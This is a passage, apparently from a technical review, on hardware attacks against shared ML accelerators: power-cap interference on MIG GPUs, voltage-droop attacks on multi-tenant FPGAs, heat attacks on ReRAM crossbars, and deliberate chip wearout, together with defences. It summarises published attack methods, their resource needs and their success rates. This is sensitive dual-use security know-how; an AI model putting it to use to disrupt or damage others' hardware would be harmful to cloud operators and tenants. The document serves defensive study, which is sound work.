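In *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems*, Martín, Flich and Hernández (2026) conclude, more reassuringly, that MIG provides a high level of isolation. They divided an A100 into two equal instances and ran an image-recognition model in each. One model ran at the highest rate it could reliably sustain while the other increased from one image per second to its own maximum, and the researchers counted how often the first missed its deadline. But the models processed one image at a time and used six of the seven compute slices, so they probably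 drew too little power to test the cap.

A tenant with one small instance would have limited influence anyway. Suppose seven tenants together draw exactly the GPU's 700 W cap, and one of them raises his share from 100 to 150 W. The GPU must then shed 50 W. Its clock speed drops by 2.3% if power varies with the cube of clock speed, or by 6.7% if power is directly proportional to it. The attacker's clock slows by the same percentage as everyone else's. He could do more harm by renting several instances, but he could do none if the other tenants left the GPU far enough below its cap.

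Existing measurements do not establish how much power one more tenant adds. *Energy Efficient Scheduling of AI/ML Workloads on Multi Instance GPUs* (2026) reports that on a GPU with a 250 W cap, the first few slices raised the power draw considerably, but once four of the seven were busy, further jobs added almost nothing. The last tenants may draw little extra power, or the GPU may have reached its cap and slowed every tenant down. To tell which, the operator would need to check the clock speed as well as the power.

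An attacker might be able to tell when a GPU is close to its power cap. In a test described in *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026), an ordinary program in a container could read the power draw of an entire A100, even though it had access to only one small MIG instance. The test used a single machine, and other operators may block the reading. Blocking it would also prevent honest tenants from using the figure to find out why their programs had slowed down.

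### What the remedies cost

Renting out only whole GPUs would end this kind of interference, but operators would need more GPUs and more electricity for the same work. In tests by Schieffer and colleagues, seven jobs sharing a GPU finished about 1.4 times as much work as the same jobs taking turns, averaged over all the programs and ways of sharing. With seven MIG instances, the jobs used 63% as much energy as when they took turns.

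Renting out only whole GPUs would also disadvantage customers. Alliance Doc's *Multi-Instance GPU*, a guide for users of Canada's research computers, explains that a job on an instance uses up less of a researcher's allocated priority than one on a full GPU, so the researcher can run more jobs and wait less. Whole-GPU rental has much less of a downside for programs that already keep a GPU busy. Qiskit and a heat simulation called hotspot gained no throughput from sharing, so an operator could give programs like these whole GPUs and divide its other GPUs into instances.

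A power budget for each instance would be fairer, since only the tenant who exceeded it would slow down. Cloud companies can already do something similar with CPUs. *Prediction-Based Power Oversubscription in Cloud Platforms* (2020) describes a test with two virtual machines on one server, one serving users and the other doing background work. Under a 230 W cap on the whole server, the user-facing program performed 18% worse. A controller that lowered the clock only on the cores doing background work protected the user-facing program but slowed the background work by 28%.

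Doing the same on a GPU is harder, because the hardware does not measure the power of each instance. *On the Partitioning of GPU Power among Multi-Instances* (2025) uses machine learning to estimate it from how busy each instance is, then scales the estimates to match the measured total. No single model worked for all workloads, and models built for particular workloads were considerably more accurate. This is a serious weakness if a tenant is hostile, because equally busy programs can draw very different amounts of power, and an attacker could choose one whose power the model underestimates. The operator would also need to slow one instance alone, but Nvidia's tool sets the clock for the whole GPU.

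Fixing the clock at a lower speed is simpler. If the speed is low enough that all seven instances can run demanding programs within the cap, no tenant can trigger throttling, and everyone gets predictable performance. But tenants also run slower when their neighbours are idle. Kuruppu and colleagues explain that an H100 normally raises its clock when it has power to spare, which a fixed clock prevents. On the H100 in Schieffer's study, fixing the clock at 1,815 MHz would reduce peak speed by up to 8.3%, and even that clock speed might not be low enough for seven power-hungry tenants.

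The last option is to choose which jobs share a GPU by how much power they need. Arima, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Hardware Resource Partitioning and Job Allocations on Modern GPUs*, varied the power cap on an A100 between 150 and 250 W. The lower caps barely affected a test that streams data through memory, but they greatly slowed matrix multiplication on the GPU's specialised circuits. Putting a program of each kind on the same GPU should therefore cause less slowdown than putting two power-hungry ones together. How the hardware is divided also matters. For one such pair, the best division that Arima and colleagues tried achieved 34% more throughput than the worst.

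Xu and colleagues built a scheduler that considers interference from both power and the cache when placing jobs. It cut the cost of serving models by up to 25% compared with earlier methods. Mosaic, the newer scheduler from Strati and colleagues, predicts slowdowns from competition for memory, caches and arithmetic units, but does not include the power cap among the causes.

Placement also depends on knowing what each program will do. Arima and colleagues first run a new program alone, without a power cap, to record its behaviour. This delays sharing for honest customers and would not stop an attacker, who could submit a program that draws little power during the trial run and much more later. An operator would have to keep measuring each tenant's power to catch the change, which MIG does not yet allow.

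## Voltage attacks on shared FPGAs that run neural networks

In laboratory tests on shared FPGAs, one tenant's circuit lowered the whole chip's supply voltage enough to corrupt another tenant's results or shut down the board. The threat is mostly a future one, because Amazon and other cloud companies still rent each FPGA to one customer at a time.

### What a tenant controls on an FPGA

Most of an FPGA is a grid of lookup tables, memories that each store the output of a small logic function for every possible input. Programmable wires link these tables to each other, to built-in multipliers and memory blocks, and to flip-flops, which store one bit each. The customer describes a circuit, and design software converts the description into a bitstream, the file that sets every table and connection. The customer can therefore build circuits for a specific neural network and replace them when the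 network changes.

An operator shares an FPGA by keeping part of the chip for its own circuits, which handle memory and networking, and renting out the rest as separate regions. The operator can load a new design into one region while the others keep running. The regions exchange no signals, but they all draw current from the same power network.

A program on a GPU mainly controls the activity factor, α in the formula for dynamic power. An FPGA tenant can also choose the clock frequency of their own circuits and influence the capacitance by deciding how much wiring each signal drives. They can start thousands of circuits on the same clock tick. Circuits that share a clock or a single "on" signal stay synchronized, unlike the GPU threads in the A100 test, which soon drifted apart.

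An attacker can also build a voltage sensor from the FPGA's programmable logic and use it to track how heavily other tenants load the shared power supply. The cloud provider's own power readings are far too slow for this. Customers of F1, Amazon's first FPGA service, could see their power use only once a minute.

### Circuits that waste power

The best-known power-wasting circuit is the ring oscillator, an odd number of inverters connected in a loop. An inverter outputs the opposite of its input, so the loop never settles and keeps flipping as fast as its gates allow, up to several billion times a second. Ring oscillators also have legitimate uses. For example, they slow down as the voltage falls, so counting the flips over a fixed time is a simple way to measure the voltage.

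Provelengios, Holcomb and Tessier (2021), in *Mitigating Voltage Attacks in Multi-Tenant FPGAs*, measured how little logic a voltage attack needs on a Stratix 10, a large Intel FPGA. When 30,000 ring oscillators were running, using 1.6% of the lookup tables, the chip drew 98 W and the host computer lost contact with the board. Running more oscillators crashed the board immediately. The oscillators partly limit their own power draw because the falling voltage slows them. Each drew about 2.6 mW when 10,000 were running but 2.3 mW when 30,000 were.

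Software can easily spot the loop of inverters in a ring oscillator, so researchers have looked for power-wasting circuits that resemble ordinary logic. Provelengios and colleagues built one from pieces of AES, a standard encryption method. Signals reach its gates at different times, so the outputs flip repeatedly before settling, which is called glitching. At an ordinary clock speed, the circuit drew less than a third as much power per unit of logic as ring oscillators, but a version that filled about 5% of the lookup tables still crashed the board every time. It pulled the 900 mV supply down by 73 mV at the worst point, compared with about 10 mV for a normal AES circuit.

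### From low voltage to late signals

When these circuits switch on, they cause a voltage droop, which delays signals as described earlier. The chip works correctly only while the clock period is long enough for the slowest signal:

t(clock) ≥ t(start) + t(logic) + t(setup) + t(skew)

Here t(clock) is the time between clock ticks, t(start) is the time a flip-flop takes to send out its bit, and t(logic) is the longest delay through the gates. t(setup) is the time the bit must stay steady at the receiving flip-flop, and t(skew) allows for ticks reaching different parts of the chip at slightly different times. A droop lengthens t(logic), and errors become possible once the right-hand side exceeds t(clock).

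Design software leaves some slack when it calculates the highest safe clock speed, and an attacker must use up this slack before causing any errors. In *Neighbors From Hell*, Boutros, Hall and colleagues (2020) measured the slack on a Stratix 10 and found that it averaged 13% of the longest signal delay, ranging from 5% to 21%. They tested a new card and expect the slack to shrink as transistors age.

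Distance also protects the victim somewhat, because the voltage falls most at the centre of the attacking circuit. Boutros and colleagues needed about half of their ring oscillators to cause errors at supposedly safe clock speeds when they let the design software mix the attacker's circuits with the victim's, and about three-quarters when the two were in separate regions.

A droop can also trip the board's voltage regulator, which converts the incoming supply to the chip's low voltage and switches off if its output strays too far. The result of an attack therefore depends largely on whether the voltage first reaches the level at which signals arrive late or the level at which the regulator switches off.

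### An image classifier that kept its accuracy

Boutros and colleagues ran the most thorough test on a neural network. They attacked HPIPE, an accelerator design that can process almost four times as many images per second as an Nvidia V100 when handling them one at a time. It ran MobileNet-V1, a compact image classifier, on 50,000 pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The attacker had a separate region with 44% of the chip's logic. One attacking circuit used 37% of the logic, and the other used 33% plus about 40% of the chip's multipliers and memory blocks.

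At the safe clock speed of 540 MHz, neither attack reduced accuracy from its normal 71.7%. Without an attack, the accelerator could run 27% to 31% faster than the safe clock before accuracy fell, and under the stronger attack it could still run 18% faster.

Boutros and colleagues attribute the network's steady accuracy under attack to its tolerance for errors. They have some direct evidence, since at certain higher clock speeds the network's outputs changed but its accuracy did not. An image classifier only has to give the right label the highest score, so small errors in the scores often make no difference. At 540 MHz, however, accuracy probably held mainly because of slack in the clock cycle, since a circuit that still gets the right answers at 637 MHz under attack has plenty of time at 540 MHz.

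The tolerance also had a limit that can't be seen from accuracy figures alone. At clock speeds above 650 or 680 MHz, depending on the attack, the accelerator could not finish the 50,000 images because late signals had reached its control logic, the circuits that direct the order of its operations. A single wrong control signal can stop the accelerator, even though the neural network may tolerate a wrong number among the millions it computes.

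The attacking circuits in this test switched the clock of a whole region on and off. Engineers also do this to save power, so ordinary design checks allow it. For the same reason, an honest tenant whose design draws a lot of power could disturb other tenants by accident.

Boutros and colleagues did crash the board with ring oscillators, but in a separate test without the neural network. They needed about 38% of the chip, while Provelengios and colleagues needed only 1.6% of the lookup tables on the same model of board. The individual oscillators must have been much weaker in the Boutros test, because the roughly 570,000 running would have drawn over 1,300 W at 2.3 mW each. An attacker's share of the chip is therefore a poor guide to how much harm they can do.

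### A board that shut down with its answers intact

In a master's thesis at Utah State University, *Adversarial Voltage Transients in Multi-Tenant FPGA Environments*, Gerber (2025) tried to corrupt the output of YOLOv3, a neural network that finds objects in pictures. He used AMD's ZCU104, a development board whose chip combines an FPGA with ordinary processors. His power-wasting circuits took up 5% of the logic, and he could choose how many to turn on.

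The attack never made the network give a wrong answer. Repeatedly switching a little under half of the circuits left the network's output bit-for-bit identical to its normal output. Switching slightly more than half crashed the whole board, usually after several seconds, and the output during those seconds was also correct. The board then stopped responding on every connection and had to be turned off and on again.

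After a crash, Gerber found that the chip's main power supply and another supply that depends on it had shut down. He thinks the regulator's protection against high or low voltage probably caused this, but he did not prove it. On the ZCU104, the FPGA logic and the processors share the main supply, so the shutdown stopped both.

An earlier study, *Stealthy-Shutdown* (Luo, Gongye and colleagues, 2020), supports his explanation. In its tests, the same model of board shut down when the on-chip sensor read about 0.83 V, which is within the chip's recommended range of 0.825 to 0.85 V. The regulator was cutting the power at a voltage where the chip should still compute correctly, which fits the perfect answers in Gerber's study. Neither study's sensors were fast enough to record the briefest dips, so the true minimum may have been lower.

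Luo and colleagues removed the regulator from a cheaper board, the AX7103, and powered the chip from a laboratory supply. The chip kept running at voltages where the board had previously shut down, so the regulator had been causing those shutdowns.

### Letting the victim do most of the work

The shutdown attack by Luo and colleagues exploits the load that other tenants already place on the power supply. The attacker monitors the voltage with his own sensor, waits until his neighbours are drawing a lot of power, and then adds a small load. The victim in their tests was a bitcoin miner, a program that repeats the same calculation and uses a lot of power.

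| Board | Share of logic the attacker needed alone | Share needed with the miner running |
|---|---|---|
| AX7103, a low-cost board | 22% | About 5% |
| ZCU104, for embedded vision | 11% | About 5% |
| ADM-PCIE-7V3, for data centres | 13% | About 8% |

The attacker's final step increased the chip's dynamic power by only about 10%. The voltage stayed low for milliseconds at a time, so the attacker did not need precise timing. An operator who looked for the biggest power consumer after the shutdown would probably blame the miner.

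Luo and colleagues did not test a neural network as the victim. An accelerator that processes images in bursts might be vulnerable in a similar way, but if it were small, the attacker would have to cause more of the voltage drop. The busiest customers would be at the greatest risk because their own load would contribute most to the drop.

### Several small attackers working together

An operator could try to prevent such attacks by giving each tenant a region too small to do harm. *DoS-FPGA* (Nassar, Machauer and colleagues, 2024), a study from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, tested whether several tenants with small regions could get around this limit by acting together. The researchers call the technique power hammering because the attackers load the power supply in repeated bursts.

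The experiment used a ZCU102, a larger relative of Gerber's board, with two attackers and one victim. Each attacker used less than 15% of the chip's lookup tables. The attackers had no normal way to communicate, so they signalled each other through small dips in the shared voltage and then attacked at the same moment. The victims were standard test circuits, not neural networks.

Most pairs of coordinated attackers succeeded in more than 90% of attempts. Uncoordinated pairs succeeded in less than 30%, because they overlapped only by chance. A single attacker never succeeded. The choice of circuit also mattered, as some pairs that included a circuit based on DES, an older encryption method, succeeded less than half the time. Nassar and colleagues ran each combination 1,000 times, so these differences are unlikely to be luck.

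The researchers also uploaded their designs to a research cloud that AMD runs with several universities. All four types of attacking circuit passed its checks and loaded onto a data-centre FPGA. The researchers tested the signalling there and found that it became less reliable as more tenants took part. They did not run the attack itself for fear of costly damage, so their 90% figure applies only to one development board.

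An attacker would also have to get his tenants onto the victim's chip. Using that cloud's real traffic, Nassar and colleagues estimated the chance of placing two attacking tenants beside a victim at 70%, and of placing four at around 30%. These estimates assume that five tenants share each FPGA, that the operator fills one chip before starting the next, and that the attacker floods the system with requests. An operator could change the odds considerably by placing tenants differently.

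### Attacks that did produce wrong results

*DeepStrike* (2021), from much the same team as *Stealthy-Shutdown*, shows that voltage attacks can corrupt neural networks on FPGAs, though the results on the Stratix 10 and the ZCU104 might suggest otherwise. The attack targeted LeNet-5, a small network that reads handwritten digits, on a PYNQ development board. The attacker tracked the network's progress by the voltage changes the network caused and struck at chosen moments. This significantly lowered the network's accuracy, and some layers were more vulnerable than others.

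Timing may explain part of the difference between these results and those of Boutros and colleagues, whose attack ran regardless of what the network was doing. But the two studies also used different boards, accelerators and networks, so comparing them cannot isolate the cause.

In *Hacking the Fabric*, Chaudhuri, Nassar and colleagues (2024) attacked the victim's design while it was still loading. A voltage droop at that point can change the bitstream and leave the victim with a circuit that stays faulty after the voltage recovers, until someone loads the design again. Loading takes milliseconds, so the attacker needs to be active only briefly.

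Chaudhuri and colleagues attacked a multiply-accumulate unit on a Pynq-Z1 board. In a neural network, this circuit multiplies pairs of numbers and adds up the results. For the first ten inputs, the output was wrong by 81% to 89%. After 1,000 inputs, the running total was 7,673, about a quarter of the correct value. A clock margin cannot help against this attack, because the circuit finishes on time but performs the wrong calculation. They tested one arithmetic unit and did not measure the effect on a whole network's accuracy.

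The attack does not work on every design. In another test, Chaudhuri and colleagues loaded three designs a total of 200 times. Each design made the board's lights blink in a different pattern. The attack caused one design to malfunction and did not affect the other two.

### Why the outcomes differ

On the ZCU104, the regulator tripped before the droop had used up the accelerator's timing slack, so Gerber saw either correct answers or none. At the safe clock speed, the attack on the Stratix 10 classifier evidently neither tripped the regulator nor used up the slack. Raising the clock speed reduced the slack, and errors then appeared without a crash. An attacker would be more likely to cause wrong results on a board with a more tolerant regulator or an accelerator running close to its maximum speed.

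The effect of an attack also depends on its switching speed. Nassar and colleagues explain that slow switching usually has no effect, faster switching can crash the chip, and still faster switching can cause errors instead. At very high speeds the disturbance usually disappears. This fits how a power supply works. A regulator can adjust to slow changes, and capacitors close to the chip can smooth out very fast ones, but a change in between can be too fast for the regulator and too slow for the capacitors.

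A crash is easier to cause than a useful error, because the attacker only needs to overload the power supply and does not need to know what the victim is running.

### Defences and the attacks they answer

| Defence | What it guards against | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Checking designs before loading | Known circuits such as ring oscillators | Power-wasting circuits that resemble normal logic |
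| Voltage sensors across the chip | An attack in progress, by locating its source | Very short bursts |
| Stopping a region's clock | Crashes caused by clocked circuits | Circuits that run without a clock |
| Cutting a region's internal connections | A single attacking tenant | A partner in another region |
| A slower clock than the chip could manage | Late signals | Shutdown by the regulator |
| A checksum on the bitstream | Faults added during loading | Nothing gets loaded, so the victim still loses service |

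Amazon checks submitted designs for ring oscillators and refuses to build a bitstream if it finds any. Provelengios and colleagues submitted two ring-oscillator variants with a flip-flop in the loop, and both passed. More advanced checkers look for short circuits, glitching and signals that drive unusually many gates, and some use machine learning to recognise malicious bitstreams. None of the studies here gives a detection rate for these checkers. An encryption-based power waster is especially hard to catch because detecting it requires identifying the circuit's purpose. Some checks also require the operator to inspect a customer's design in detail, and customers may fear copying.

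Provelengios and colleagues report much better evidence for voltage sensors. They divided part of a Stratix 10 into four regions and put nine ring-oscillator sensors in each. The sensors used less than 0.1% of the chip's logic. A processor on the chip read them every 5 microseconds and stopped a region's clock if the average count there fell to 93% of normal or less. This prevented a crash in all 1,000 attacks, taking 9.95 microseconds on average, and the other three regions kept running.

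The system responds in 9.95 microseconds, which is fast enough to act before the regulator does but too slow to prevent late signals. In that time, an accelerator at 540 MHz goes through more than 5,000 clock cycles, any of which could produce an error. The system can also miss an attacker who turns circuits on and off in bursts shorter than 5 microseconds. It cannot stop circuits that need no clock, but it can still identify the tenant running them, whom the operator can then ban.

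The 1,000 successes all involved the same attack from the same region. Provelengios and colleagues did not report how often the system would stop an honest tenant with a demanding design. This matters because a false alarm freezes a paying customer's work, which is the attacker's goal.

LoopBreaker, a defence from the Karlsruhe group, disables the connections inside a suspect region instead of its clock. In the tests of coordinated attacks, Nassar and colleagues directed it at one of the two attackers in advance, but it usually still failed. The two attackers needed less than two microseconds together to weaken the supply enough for the remaining one to finish the attack alone. LoopBreaker could in principle stop several tenants at once, but it would need more than one of the chip's reconfiguration ports, and the manufacturer allows only one to be active at a time. Disrupting the signals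 the attackers use to coordinate might work better, since without coordination they succeeded less than a third of the time.

The clock margin protected the Stratix 10 classifier without any need to detect attacks, but it slows the classifier. If 637 MHz is safe even under attack, running at 540 MHz gives up about 15% of the possible performance. Boutros and colleagues suggest recovering some of this with a few timing detectors that adjust the clock as the voltage changes and use less than 1% of the chip's resources. They did not test how well the detectors would respond to a sudden attack.

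A checksum is a number calculated from a file's contents, so it changes if the file is damaged. In tests by Chaudhuri and colleagues, a checksum detected the corrupted bitstream and stopped it from loading, but the loading system then held back the other designs in the queue, so the attacker still blocked service even without corrupting results. The checksum is turned off for encrypted bitstreams, so a customer who encrypts a design to protect it from copying may lose this safeguard.

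Several other remedies also stop every user. Amazon's F1 can turn off the clock for the whole FPGA board if the board draws more than 85 W. This protects the hardware, but on a shared chip an attacker could easily use it to halt the other users. Gerber points to a tamper monitor built into his board's chip that can respond to abnormal voltages. Its strictest response resets the whole chip, and the chips in F1 do not have the monitor.

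Giving each region its own power supply within the chip, as Boutros and colleagues propose, would be a more lasting solution, but it requires new hardware. Luo and colleagues suggest larger regulators, which would raise the threshold for a shutdown but cost more. Gerber's suggestion, which needs no new chips, is that operators allow only designs from a trusted library on shared FPGAs and require customers with their own designs to rent a whole FPGA. Customers could then no longer build power-wasting circuits on shared FPGAs, but they would lose much of the freedom that makes FPGAs attractive.

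### Who shares an FPGA today

Amazon Web Services says that the FPGAs in its F1 service "are dedicated to the instance", meaning the customer's virtual machine. Its newer F2 service also rents out whole FPGAs. *Announcing the general availability of Amazon EC2 F2.6xlarge* (2025) introduced a size with one FPGA, in addition to the existing sizes with four and eight. In *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs* (2026), Etim, Erol and Szefer confirm that both services still give each FPGA to one tenant at a time, and conclude that attacks between tenants on the same chip are not yet directly possible there. AMD's research cloud also gives each FPGA to one tenant at a time.

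A customer who rents a whole FPGA could still crash it, but he would interrupt only his own work on that chip. The operator might have to reset the board before renting it out again.

Sharing could become more common because modern FPGAs are often larger than one customer needs. But a single customer's FPGA can already contain circuits from several sources, because companies often buy ready-made circuit blocks from other firms and combine them with their own designs. Provelengios and colleagues point out that a malicious block could attack the rest of the chip, although they know of no vendor that has done this.

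## Heat that leaves lasting damage

Most of the attacks described so far stop doing harm when the attacker's program ends or somebody restarts the board. The main cases of lasting damage are the two Xeon processors that Chen and Oswald destroyed and the RTX 3090 cards with poor soldering. Heat could also do lasting harm, because it can change the data stored in some kinds of memory and makes every chip wear out faster. But the evidence that an attacker could exploit these effects comes almost entirely from simulation.

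### Weights stored as conductance

Resistive memory (ReRAM) stores data in a thin oxide layer between two electrodes. A voltage pulse raises or lowers the layer's conductance (how easily current passes through it), and the new value remains when the power goes off. An accelerator can store a neural network's weights this way and do the arithmetic inside the memory, so it doesn't have to fetch them from elsewhere.

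The cells form a grid called a crossbar. The accelerator applies the inputs as voltages to the rows, and each cell passes a current equal to its voltage times its conductance. The currents add up along each column:

I = V₁G₁ + V₂G₂ + V₃G₃ + …

Here V₁ is the voltage on the first row and G₁ is the conductance of the cell where that row meets the column. The total is one result of a matrix multiplication, and a converter turns it into a number. Each cell can hold only a few distinct levels, so an 8-bit weight might take up four cells.

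The total is correct only if the conductances stay at the values the owner set. In *PHANTOM*, Bommana, Bishnoi and colleagues (2026) simulated an attack in which one tenant's heat shifts the conductances of another tenant's cells. They call it power hammering, the name the Karlsruhe researchers used for their voltage attack on FPGAs, but here the harm comes from heat.

In the model, a cell at its highest conductance passes 20 times as much current as one at its lowest when the chip is at 27 °C, but only 10 times as much at 127 °C. If a neighbour warms the chip from 27 to 67 °C, the ratio falls to 16 because the high-conductance cell passes 20% less current than it should, while the current through low-conductance cells does not change. The column totals are therefore too small, and the converter produces wrong numbers that pass into the next layer of the network.

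A cell's power is V²G, where the input sets the voltage V and the weight sets the conductance G, so an attacker can heat his part of the chip by running a model with large weights and large inputs. Sending extreme inputs to an ordinary model caused no measurable heating, because the attacker controlled the values only in the first layer. The attacker therefore has to be a tenant who supplies his own model.

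### Simulated attacks on three image classifiers

The simulated chip consists of tiles with 96 crossbars each, and no two tenants share a tile. The victims were three neural networks that sort small photographs into ten classes. The table gives the results of the strongest attack when the attacker had 80% of the tiles.

| Victim | Tiles on the chip | Temperature rise | Normal accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
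|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 205 | Over 30 °C | 93.14% | 54.57% |
| DenseNet40 | 340 | Over 40 °C | 86.92% | 17.76% |
| VGG8 | 70 | About 15 °C | 85.90% | 81.61% |

The attack made DenseNet40 almost useless, since random guessing would be right 10% of the time. VGG8 lost much less accuracy, which Bommana and colleagues attribute to its smaller chip, where the attacker had fewer tiles to heat. In all three networks, the losses became serious only when the attacker controlled at least half the tiles. An operator who checks tenants' weights for unusual patterns could still miss the attack, because a version with normal-looking weights also considerably reduced the accuracy of ResNet18 and DenseNet40.

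The researchers also simulated chips with two stacked layers, one for each tenant. A victim in the layer next to the heat sink usually lost less than 5% accuracy, while a victim in the other layer was much more exposed.

Nobody has built this shared accelerator or run the attack on hardware, but Bommana and colleagues compared their conductance model with measurements of 100 ReRAM cells on a research chip. Between 27 and 127 °C, the ratio of highest to lowest conductance fell by 40% on the chip and 50% in the model, which they consider close agreement.

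The chip matches the simulation less closely than those two percentages suggest. On the chip, the high conductance fell by 21%, from 190 to 150 nanosiemens, and the low one rose by a third, from 15 to 20. The simulation halved the high conductance and left the low one unchanged. In a real column, the extra current from low-conductance cells would partly offset the loss from high-conductance cells, so accuracy might fall less than the simulation predicts. The chip also used a different oxide from the one the model was based on, which may explain some of the difference.

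The sensitivity of ReRAM accelerators to heat is well established. *Thermal Heating in ReRAM Crossbar Arrays* (2022), a review, cites earlier work in which a 100-degree rise reduced accuracy by a factor of up to six. It also notes that most designers of these accelerators had not accounted for it.

The proposed defence protects the 10% of weights in each layer that matter most to the network's accuracy. The operator sets the cells that store these weights to the lowest conductance, where heat has little effect, and a digital circuit adds the missing amount to each column's total. In most of the simulated cases, this brought accuracy back to within 1 to 2 percentage points of normal and used about 6% more energy. It failed for DenseNet40 when the attacker had 80% of the tiles.

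Bommana and colleagues therefore recommend temperature sensors that raise an alarm when the temperature rises by 25 °C, which is about the largest rise the digital circuit can correct. A lower threshold would wrongly flag more tenants. They also advise operators to keep a shared chip below about 150 tiles and to avoid surrounding one tenant's tiles with another's.

### Do the errors outlast the attack?

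Bommana and colleagues point out that their simulated attack leaves the stored data unaltered. Conductance in the simulation depends only on the present temperature, so the right values return when the chip cools. Long heating might permanently shift the conductance of real cells, but the study did not test this.

*NeuroHammer* (2021) describes a ReRAM attack whose effects last. Writing repeatedly to some cells heats a neighboring cell until its stored bit flips. ReRAM keeps its contents without power, so the wrong bit survives restarts until somebody rewrites the cell. This attack was also only simulated, and the attacker must be able to write to cells next to the victim's. The hardware still works, so the owner could repair the damage by reloading the model.

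### Wires that wear out

One cause of wear in ordinary chips is electromigration, in which the electrons flowing through a wire gradually push its metal atoms along. The gaps left behind can eventually break the wire, and atoms that pile up elsewhere can touch a neighbouring wire and cause a short circuit.

James Black, an engineer at Motorola, published the standard estimate of a wire's life in the late 1960s:

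MTTF = A × J⁻ⁿ × e^(Ea/kT)

MTTF is the mean time to failure, A is a constant for the type of wire, and J is the current density (the current per unit of cross-sectional area). The exponent n is usually between 1 and 2. Ea is the activation energy, the energy an atom needs to move out of place. T is the temperature in kelvins, and k is Boltzmann's constant, 8.617 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts per kelvin.

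Suppose a wire runs at 95 °C (368.15 K) instead of 80 °C (353.15 K), with the same current and an activation energy of 0.9 electronvolts, a typical value for copper. A and J cancel out, leaving

MTTF(80 °C) / MTTF(95 °C) = e^[(0.9/k) × (1/353.15 − 1/368.15)] = e^1.205 ≈ 3.3

The hotter wire lasts about 30% as long, so an expected life of ten years becomes three. The result depends heavily on the activation energy. At 0.7 electronvolts, the wire would last 3.9 years.

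A program that heats a chip also makes it draw more current. In the worked example at the start, a rise of 15 °C took 250 W of extra power. If the chip went from 450 to 700 W at the same voltage, its supply current would rise by 56%. With n = 2, that would shorten the life of the supply wires by a further factor of 2.4, bringing the total to a factor of about eight.

### Transistors that slow down

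Transistors also age, mainly through negative-bias temperature instability, or NBTI. It affects PMOS transistors, the kind that switch on when their input is 0. While one is on, charge gradually gets trapped beneath its gate. The transistor then needs more voltage to switch on, so it switches more slowly. Some of the charge escapes when the transistor is off, so the damage partly reverses.

Mashburn, Knechtel and colleagues (2025), in *Targeted Wearout Attacks in Microprocessor Cores*, calculate the added delay along a chain of logic gates as

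Δd = A × e^(−nEa/kT) × tⁿ × Σ[β/(1 − β)]ⁿ

Here A is a fitting constant, t is time, and n is about 1/6. Each gate's β is the fraction of time its transistor is switched on, and the sum covers all the gates in the chain. Because n is small, most of the slowdown comes early. The delay added in the first month takes about 64 months to double.

Once the added delay uses up the chip's timing margin, the chip makes errors like those in a voltage droop, but they recur whenever a program uses the slowed gates.

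### Programs and circuits made to speed up ageing

In *MAGIC*, Karimi, Kanuparthi and colleagues (2015) showed in simulation how a program could speed up NBTI. They looked for instructions that kept the transistors along a processor's slowest path switched on. On the OpenSPARC T1, a processor whose design is public, the program slowed this path by 10.92% after one month and 16.8% after six. Random instructions slowed it by 0.28% and 0.41% over the same periods. With a typical timing margin of about 10%, the processor would start making errors within a month.

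This attack required control of the operating system, because ordinary switching between programs would interrupt the stress, and it was not meant for tenants. Karimi and colleagues imagined phone owners wearing out a damaged phone to get a replacement under warranty, manufacturers slowing old products to sell new ones, and a supplier sabotaging military equipment. As defenses, they proposed moving programs between processor cores at intervals, which reduced performance by 0.14% in simulation, or running instructions that let the transistors recover, which reduced it by 0.18%.

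Mashburn and colleagues removed the need to control the operating system. Their attacker uses an ordinary user account to age one circuit path in the processor's decimal arithmetic unit, which other users share. In a simulated open-source processor, the best attack shortened the path's life by a factor of 7.1 compared with the average across a set of standard benchmarks. A path that should last five years would fail in about eight months. The processor would keep running, but some calculations would be wrong.

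With n = 1/6, only about 39% more added delay at any given time is enough to shorten the processor's life by a factor of 7.1. One of the ordinary benchmarks shortened it by a factor of 3.4. By contrast, the malicious program in *MAGIC* added 39 times as much delay in a month as random instructions did. The two simulations used different processors, ageing models and comparison programs, and the wide gap between their results suggests that neither is a reliable guide to a commercial chip.

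*Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition* (Heidary and Joardar, 2026) assumes a dishonest chip factory or design supplier that swaps the input wires of the adders inside a neural-network accelerator's multipliers. The answers stay the same, because A + B equals B + A, but some transistors spend more time under stress. In simulation, accuracy held steady at first and then fell. After four years, the average loss was 51% for image classifiers and 14% for transformers, the type of network behind chatbots. A tenant could not do this, because the attacker must change the circuit before the factory makes the chip.

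No published experiment appears to have worn out a physical GPU with a program written for the purpose.

### Is deliberate ageing too slow to matter?

Temperature limits make it hard to wear out a chip with heat alone. The GPU's thermal slowdown limits how hot a program can make it, and good cooling usually keeps it well below that point. *ClusterBench* (2026) reports a median of 53 °C for 384 water-cooled H100s in heavy matrix multiplication benchmarks. By Black's equation, with the same activation energy as before, a wire lasts more than 11 times as long at 53 °C as at 80 °C. Air-cooled GPUs run closer to the limit, and the air-cooled A100s in the same study slowed down as they got hotter.

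Owners may also replace the hardware before it wears out. Suppose the wires would last ten years at 80 °C and the owner replaces the GPU after five. To make the wires fail before then, an attacker would have to keep the GPU at 95 °C for about 2.1 years. Renting the GPU for that long at an illustrative $2 an hour would cost about $37,000, perhaps more than the owner would lose. If the attacker also raised the current as in the earlier example, he would need about eight and a half months.

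The threat is probably smaller than even that shorter time suggests. Honest customers run GPUs at full power for months to train models, so manufacturers presumably design the wires for it. If so, an attacker would only take away the extra life that gentler use would have given. However, Black's equation gives the mean time to failure for many similar wires, and in a large fleet, extra heat would make the weakest ones fail sooner.

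The temperature argument is much weaker against programs that target particular transistors. In *MAGIC*, running the processor at 100 °C instead of 80 °C increased the slowdown after a month only from 10.92% to 12.9%. The attacks by Mashburn and colleagues used about as much power as normal programs, so they would not trigger a power or temperature limit.

Other obstacles protect a GPU better. The attacker needs a detailed plan of the circuit, which GPU makers do not publish, so he would have to reverse-engineer it from the chip. He also has to keep a program running on the same chip for months, and idle periods or other customers' programs would let some transistors recover. A tenant who wants to disrupt a service can far more easily cause throttling or a crash.

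### What failure records show

Accelerators fail often enough that an operator might not notice deliberate wear. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that a recurring training job at Meta on about 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, or one for each server about every 14 months. The paper estimates that a job on 100,000 GPUs would fail every 18 minutes.

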